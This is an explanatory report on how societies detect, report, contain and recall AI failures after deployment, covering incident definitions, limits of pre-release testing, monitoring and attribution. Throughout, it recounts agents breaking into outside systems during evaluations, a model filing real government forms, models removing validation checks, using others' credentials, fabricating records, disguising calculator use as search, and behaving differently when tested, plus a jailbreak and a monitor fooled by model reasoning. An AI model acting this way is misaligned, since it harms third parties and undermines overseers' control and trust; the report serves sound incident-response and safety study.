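# Societal resilience to AI after deployment: incident reporting, auditing, containment and recall

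## What happens after an AI system is released, and what resilience means

Societal resilience to AI concerns how a society copes with AI failures that come to light after people have started using the systems. Developers test their models before release, but some failures appear only in use, and some models cannot be withdrawn once released. When a failure occurs, someone has to notice it, tell the people who can act on it, find the cause, stop the damage and fix whatever allowed it. Carmakers, airlines and computer-security teams have done this kind of work for decades, while AI developers and governments are still developing their own processes for it.

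### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

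Where a repair has to be made depends on whether the fault is in the model or in the system built around it. If a system gives dangerous advice because its content filter has a gap, the company that runs the system can fix the filter without changing the model. If the fault is in the model's weights, it can appear in every system that other companies have built on the same model, and fixing one company's filter does not protect the others.

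An agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's accounts to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human oversight. People have less time to intervene when an agent makes a mistake than when a chatbot does, because an agent can send an email or move money itself, while a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

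### Who holds the off switch

Who can stop an AI model depends on how its developer released it. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with their weights, code and training data. Four cases are enough to explain who can stop a model.

| Form of release | Who runs the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer, for its own staff and agents | The developer |
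| Selected customers | Usually the developer or a cloud company under contract | The developer, for all customers at once; each customer, for its own use |
| Public hosted access | The developer or a cloud company under contract | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Each holder, for that holder's copy only |

The table includes internal use because it is also deployment, and because a model can do harm outside the company before any outsider has access to it. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the actions reached an outside party. His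 broader tally, which includes other documented instances, is over 80, but the total depends considerably on who counts them.

The most important difference between the third and fourth rows is whether the developer can make users switch to a corrected version. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a contracted cloud company, so the host can update it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real barrier to casual misuse. However, a determined misuser can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. If a hosted model's weights were stolen, its developer would be in much the same position without having chosen to release them. As of December 2025,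 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft.

News reports tend to blur the differences between containment, suspension and recall. Containment means stopping an event in progress from spreading or doing more harm, for example by cutting an agent's network connection. Suspension means cutting off access to a hosted model, temporarily or permanently. Recall means withdrawing a model from people who already have it. A developer that suspends a hosted model has no copies to collect from its customers, but one that regrets publishing a model's weights would need a recall, which no one has the means to complete.

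### Incidents and near misses

The term "AI incident" is new and has at least two meanings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether harm must actually have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, also includes "near harm". Laws use still narrower categories, each with its own threshold for what counts.

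The wider sense of "incident" is more useful for prevention. In this sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or breaks a protective limit. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails only because its password expired the night before. A record limited to harm would omit this event, yet the next agent may have a valid password. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

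Incidents are harder to count than to define. If a flaw in one model harms ten thousand people through two hundred products, it could count as one incident, two hundred or ten thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's unsolved problems. Until the field agrees on a method, a rising total in a database may reflect more failures, more users or a change in counting method.

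### When the AI system is the source

The existing vocabulary for computer security incidents fits only some AI incidents. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get out of control during training and evaluation. It also introduced the term "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence" but doesn't imply any particular level of ability. An executive order directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

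A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action. The incident also need not harm anyone outside the company. The agencies separately define a control near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

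They contrast this with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target of the harm, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders on its own initiative or moves machinery may cause a control incident without breaking into any system.

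A case Hoefer recounts shows why the old vocabulary is inadequate. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Over May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A security team looking for an intrusion would have found nothing to report, even though the model's move from the practice environment into a live government process is close to a textbook control incident.

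The word "uninstructed" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the web pages, emails or files an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an order. NIST, NSA and CISA count such an action as instructed because an adversarial source directed it, even though the operator did not want it. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way, and consider neither to be the primary cause of a control incident. According to a lawyer's analysis in the National Law Review, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. After a prompt injection, responders can look for the attacker and close the entry point, but when nobody gave the order, they have to look for the cause in the model, its task or its surroundings and start the repair there.

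The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar calls this exclusion a blind spot for companies on the receiving end. He has a point, because a company whose records an agent has altered sees the same damage whoever gave the order. The objection is weaker as a complaint about coverage, because a break-in by an injected agent is still a cybersecurity incident, and he advises victims to report it as one. The practical problem seems to be timing. The victim's logs show what the agent did, but whether anyone told it to do so may be visible only in the operator's records, so people will often have to respond before they know which kind of event they have.

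These two categories still leave out a lot. A person can use an AI system to commit fraud, and someone can rely on a wrong answer from a system that nobody has attacked. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) therefore groups misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together as harms that arise from AI systems, separate from attacks that target them.

### Resilience and layered defence

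Developers can prevent only part of this, so society also needs defences that work even when developers have not taken the right precautions. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's capacity to resist a shock or harm from AI beforehand, absorb it while it lasts, recover afterwards, and adapt so that it has fewer weak points when the next one comes. They give examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A second login check makes a break-in less likely (resist). A network divided into sections lets a hospital or power company isolate the infected part and keep the rest running (absorb). Backups that are not connected to any network let the organisation rebuild without paying a ransom (recover). Reports of the attack go to a body that can use them to improve everyone's defences (adapt).

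The parts also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, and flights continued to run late. Similarly, an organisation that has prepared well for the failure of its own AI system can still have to stop work because a supplier has not prepared.

Resilience rests on layered defence, or defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards, none of which has to be perfect. The standard comparison is with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together let through far fewer. Suppose three layers each miss one failure in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 of failures, or 1 in 125. If they have the same weakness, that share can be as high as 1 in 5, in which case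 two of the layers add nothing. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether they fail for different reasons. For example, a monitor built on the same model as the agent it monitors may add little protection, because both may miss the same problems.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work for AI, and they took the examples in their overview from precedents that did not involve AI. They expect layered defence to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less against slow, diffuse effects such as those on the labour market.

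### From a faulty part to a faulty model

A faulty car part shows how reporting, auditing, containment and recall work together. A brake hose passes every factory test, but after two winters on the road some hoses begin to crack. Drivers and mechanics notice, and a garage reports the cracks to the manufacturer and the road-safety authority. Engineers investigate and trace them to one batch of rubber. Outside inspectors audit the factory to see whether it carries out the quality checks described in its paperwork. A good regime also sends inspectors in years when nothing has cracked. The manufacturer contains the problem by halting deliveries and telling owners not to drive, then recalls the cars and replaces the hoses. Finally, the industry adapts, perhaps by adding a cold-weather test to its standard.

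The same steps apply to AI: notice, report, investigate, audit, contain, recall, adapt. They seldom happen in order, and containment in particular usually cannot wait for the investigation. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), use "reporting" only for a formal notice to a designated government body, and "information sharing" for the continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its incident framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable", and concludes that organisations need ways to detect and limit damage as well as to prevent it.

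The comparison with the hose fails in three ways, the first being that models can be copied. Each hose sits in one car, and the manufacturer can count how many it has replaced. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original, and no register lists who has one. With a hosted model, though, the developer can replace the faulty part for every customer at once, which no carmaker can do.

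AI behaviour also varies from run to run. An agent that did something alarming one day may do the same task properly the next, and NIST, NSA and CISA name this "nondeterministic nature" among the reasons why ordinary security practice is not enough. Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure, so they depend on records made at the time. The variation also makes repairs hard to confirm. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, an unrepaired model will still pass ten test runs about 99% of the time.

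One AI model can also underlie thousands of products, whereas a brake hose goes into a few models of car. Many users of those AI products have never heard of the model's developer. Indicators of harm are scattered among cloud providers, app makers and their customers, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single one of them can see them all. Switching the model off stops the products that were working along with those that were not. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

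## Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their most capable models before release, but reporting systems and recall plans are still needed for the problems those tests miss. Bengio and colleagues, in the report that the previous section drew on, found that such tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that reliable testing had become harder over the preceding year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about laboratory evaluations. This conclusion rests on several separate claims, only some of which better tests would resolve.

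### What a clean test result proves

A test is a sample. Suppose a model fails at a fraction p of the tasks people give it, and testers try n of those tasks, picked independently. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. Statisticians commonly draw that line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

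Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify mechanical and electrical equipment, a practice that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as well established.

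To turn a rate into a number of failures, multiply it by the number of tasks, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, the results look like this:

| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
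| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system completes 10,000 test runs without a failure and is then used a million times a day, the number of daily failures could be zero or as high as about 300, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Whether that much testing is worthwhile depends on how harmful the failure is, since a company can tolerate 300 clumsy emails a day but not 300 deleted databases.

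Ordinary test sets fall far short of three million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands, while deployed models process billions a day. To learn more from a small test, the researchers estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, since a query that the model refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer that a rare failure is probably coming, but can hardly rule one out.

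Developers can fix the failures they find, but not the kinds they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats these unseen kinds much as a naturalist treats undiscovered species. The classic estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals recorded. Similarly, if 40 kinds of failure each turned up once in 1,000 test sessions, the next session has about a 4% chance of revealing a new kind.

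Li and colleagues developed a stricter method that gives developers an upper limit on that chance. Developers can check the limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%, while the rule of three would give the same figure after 30 clean runs. Part of the difference comes from the stricter guarantee, but much of it comes from the many rare ways coding agents can fail.

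### When tests do not resemble use

These calculations assume that testers draw their tasks from the same mix that users will bring, or from one that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues state this condition explicitly, but it is hard to meet. Volunteers who try an early version are not typical users, and people find new uses for a model once they have it. Ten thousand test runs in English without a failure don't show how often the model will fail in Welsh. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

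The best published attempt to meet the condition is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and after release the researchers compared these forecasts with what happened. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older prompts.

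For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking" by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the researchers found 35.2. In this behaviour, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering may reduce. Engineering will help less with very rare events. As Williams and colleagues point out, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

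Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra likewise reports more signs of such awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In an OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six models heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a test than in roughly comparable real use.

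### Changes after release

Even a perfect test covers a system only as it was when tested. After release, companies connect the model to new tools, adjust it for their own purposes and give it longer tasks.

Developers use extra software, called a scaffold, to connect a model to tools or to other copies of itself. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models available in February 2026 through four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three common scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average score. The third splits a task into pieces, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers, and it lowered the average by 7.3 percentage points. Some individual scores changed much more. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8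 points better.

Some of this is a measurement problem. The scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before most copies of the model saw them, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on its own. But a customer who reads a safety score still cannot tell whether it applies to the product they have built, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

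Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can do more harm with less warning. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that fine-tuned its assistant this way to make it friendlier, then reran the standard benchmarks, would have missed the problem.

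Longer tasks raise the risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake at each step. The chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over ten steps and about 39% over 500. In practice, an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it and make things worse, so the real figure could be lower or higher. After incidents with a model built for long-running work, OpenAI similarly concluded in July 2026 that evaluations are most useful when they match real tasks in length as well as content.

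Attackers also keep looking for bypasses after the developer's testers have finished. One bypass that Bengio and colleagues mention needed no technical skill, because putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training. A developer can test for every bypass it knows of and still face a new one the following month. One such bypass preceded the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

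Developers can and should test a model again after each of their own updates. But they cannot retest after every change, because they may never learn what a customer has connected to a hosted model, and they have no way of knowing how other people have modified an open-weight one.

### Harms that depend on the surroundings

Some harms arise only when a model's outputs reach outside institutions. Suppose an assistant writes excellent appeals against parking fines, and testers rate every letter highly. If 50,000 people use it in a month, an office with staff for 2,000 appeals stops functioning, and people with urgent cases wait along with everyone else. Inspecting the letters would not reveal this problem, because none of them is faulty.

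Something similar can happen between AI systems. One company's agent chases unpaid invoices by email, while another company's agent opens a support ticket for every email and sends a reply. Each works correctly in its own tests, but once someone connects them, they could exchange thousands of messages overnight.

Developers could run several agents together in simulated offices, which would probably catch the email loop. But a simulation contains only the reactions its designers thought of, and the designers of a writing assistant have little reason to model a parking office. Releasing the model to a few customers first helps more, because real institutions then respond while the model's use is still limited. Some effects appear only at full scale, however, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers and the companies using their models may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across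 many people. This kind of failure falls outside laboratory tests almost by definition, but researchers have measured it far less than the others, so its size is uncertain.

### Why limiting capabilities becomes harder

Finding a danger is useful only if someone can act on it. The usual response is to limit the model's capabilities by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or restricting who may use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why society cannot rely on this alone.

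The cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling, so smaller developers catch up. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to more developers each year, perhaps eventually including private individuals, whom governments could not practically supervise and arguably should not. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models of the day avoid this problem, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't stop anyone who can afford it from training a model as capable as the most advanced ones of a few years earlier.

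Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Other people use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Weights can also leak. Those of Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company made the model available to researchers on request. A careful developer can prevent some of these failures in its own models but cannot make less careful developers do the same.

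Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses questions about virology may hinder a would-be terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who work on disease. This harm starts on the first day, while the benefit of restriction shrinks as cheap training spreads. Restriction therefore becomes less worthwhile as a technology ages, which is why Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt to capabilities it can no longer contain.

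This argument is strongest for capabilities that many groups can already reproduce. It is weaker when only one or two developers have a capability, because restricting access then gives others time to prepare, even if only a few months.

### What testing can still do

Testing before release still matters because, for some harms, it is the last chance to act. No one can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or make someone forget instructions for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were right to treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution, since even a clean test proves little.

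The rule of three also applies only to testers who run ordinary tasks and wait for something to go wrong. Testers who deliberately search for failures can do much better. OpenAI gives automated auditing agents large amounts of computing power for this search. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search may find in a day a failure that random sampling would miss in a million runs. It cannot show how often the failure will happen in real use, so developers need both kinds of test.

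Testing also gives responders something to compare an incident with. If a developer publishes the misbehaviour rates it expects, anyone who monitors the released model can check them, and a rate 20 times higher than the forecast is a reason to investigate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release, their audit detected the behaviour, so staff could have used the method to learn what to look for. The comparison works only if the test report is specific. The Singapore Consensus recommends that reports record the version of the system, its environment, the task and the criteria for success, among other details. Without these, a responder cannot tell whether an incident contradicts the test results or falls outside what was tested.

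Failures found after release should also inform testing. OpenAI turned failures it had observed in its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. Developers can do this only if someone has noticed and recorded the failures, so good testing requires good incident reporting.

### Incidents during testing

Testing a model can itself expose the world to it, as happened in many incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation, and an Anthropic model filed visa applications with the State Department during a test.

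Realistic tests need realistic surroundings. An agent in a sealed environment cannot email a stranger or damage another company's records, but it may detect that the environment is artificial, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Connecting it to live systems solves that problem, but Williams and colleagues point out that the harms a developer wants to forecast, such as leaking sensitive information, could then happen during the evaluation. They instead used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, with read-only access to some real services. When another model had to pick out the real session from a pair, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. This result is encouraging, but the researchers tested the method only on coding work by OpenAI's own employees.

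Developers have already changed course because of such events. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after the incidents there. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Response plans should therefore be ready by the time a model can first reach a system its developer does not control, which may be during a training run or an evaluation, months before release. By then the developer needs working logs, a way to cut the connection and staff who will answer when an outsider calls. The outsider is in a harder position, because it may be dealing with a model the developer has not yet announced.

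## How failures are noticed and traced to a system

Detection means noticing that an AI system has caused harm, and attribution means working out which system it was. Different people often do these, sometimes months apart. In one 2026 case, PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after it went online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company learned only from a later review that one of its models had uploaded the package during a test.

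### What developers can see

A developer that hosts its own model can see more of how people use it than anyone else can, because every request passes through the developer's computers. Software can check each conversation or agent run as it happens, alert staff and sometimes block the next step. Developers also look for deliberate misuse. WDBO (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's researchers found spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and others misusing the company's services.

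A monitor misses anything that does not pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one large gap of this kind. A monitor may also lack context. If an agent deletes 400 customer records, the developer's log shows the command, but only the customer knows whether those records were duplicates it wanted to remove.

Staff can also search stored logs weeks later. By then they can read the whole run, and they may know what to look for because another company has reported a similar failure. But the damage has already happened, and they can search only what the company kept.

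Privacy commitments further restrict what developers can monitor. If a hospital's contract forbids the developer to store its conversations, an automatic check can still run during each one, but the developer can't later search them for a new kind of failure discovered six months afterward. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer can't see any of the conversations.

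### Why most alerts are false

Serious failures are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 goes badly wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Over a million runs, the results look like this:

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 999,000 |
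| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

The chance that a flagged run is really bad is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, finding the nine bad runs takes one person about 168 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

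Catching all ten bad runs would hardly change this ratio, whereas cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, so roughly one alert in 12 would be real. Developers can get a similar effect by adding a slower second check. If that check keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain. However, the two checks together miss about two bad runs instead of one. As with any layered defence, the benefit shrinks if the same thing causes both checks to fail.

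### What people outside the company notice

An organisation harmed by an AI system can see the effects on its own computers, which the developer often cannot, but it may struggle to recognise them. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not pick up unauthorised actions by AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

Users notice failures that no security tool looks for, such as a wrong answer about a tax deadline. But each user sees only a few conversations and may never learn that an answer was wrong. Outside researchers can repeat a test hundreds of times and compare several models. PBS reported that a finding by Amazon researchers about Claude Fable 5 alarmed the White House. However, researchers can test only the models they have access to. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research, and only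 a few OpenAI employees used it.

Journalists can reveal what a company has found but not published. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public about the hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. But journalists need someone to give them a lead, and they cannot search a company's logs themselves.

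Public databases collect cases from many companies, so they can reveal patterns that no single company would see. A database built from news reports has the same gaps as the news, and its entries can differ widely in kind. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor, does not count the government order that led to Fable 5's suspension as an incident, because no harm had occurred. Another entry, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers a laboratory finding from simulations and has an AI-generated summary.

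### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and compromised parts of its production systems between Saturday the 11th and Monday the 13th. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from noise, and that a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

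Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model running on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

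On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach and said it had reported it to law enforcement. The company knew an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It thought an attacker might have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. Hugging Face could reasonably assume that someone had directed the agents, but nobody had told them to attack the company.

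OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems on 19 July. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside storage account, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

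Attribution therefore came a week after the break-in ended, partly through luck. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and had contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Each company also held evidence that made sense only when combined with the other's.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings too. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents using the board and probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and made some repairs, then resumed cybersecurity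 evaluations on 7 July, four days before the breach began. Leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board.

The alarms had gone off and people had investigated them, but they treated each event as a local fault to repair, when together the events showed agents repeatedly getting past their limits. More sensitive alarms would not have solved this problem. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that a review system from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, but that system was not in use during the evaluation.

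### Anthropic's search through its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

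Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone looked for it. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests and who was responsible for reading them. The office also noted that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about unusual traffic.

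The review was fast but incomplete. Anthropic (2026) reported in a follow-up that its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first check for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Reading these at ten minutes each would take one person more than 700 working years, so Claude did the second check. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that none were missed, since Claude was reviewing other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

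Anthropic also tested which of its newer monitors would have caught the original three incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning after the fact missed the malicious PyPI package, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors should therefore check what a model writes about its situation against evidence from its tools and the network.

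### How long the news takes to arrive

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident happens, when someone detects it and when those affected hear about it. Public disclosure adds a fourth date.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 84 days before notice | About a month before notice | By September 2026 | By September 2026 |
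| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| State Department forms (Anthropic) | May 2026, and August 2025 or August 2026 | Unclear | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Break-ins at three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Probably about July 2026 | Unclear | About September 2026 |

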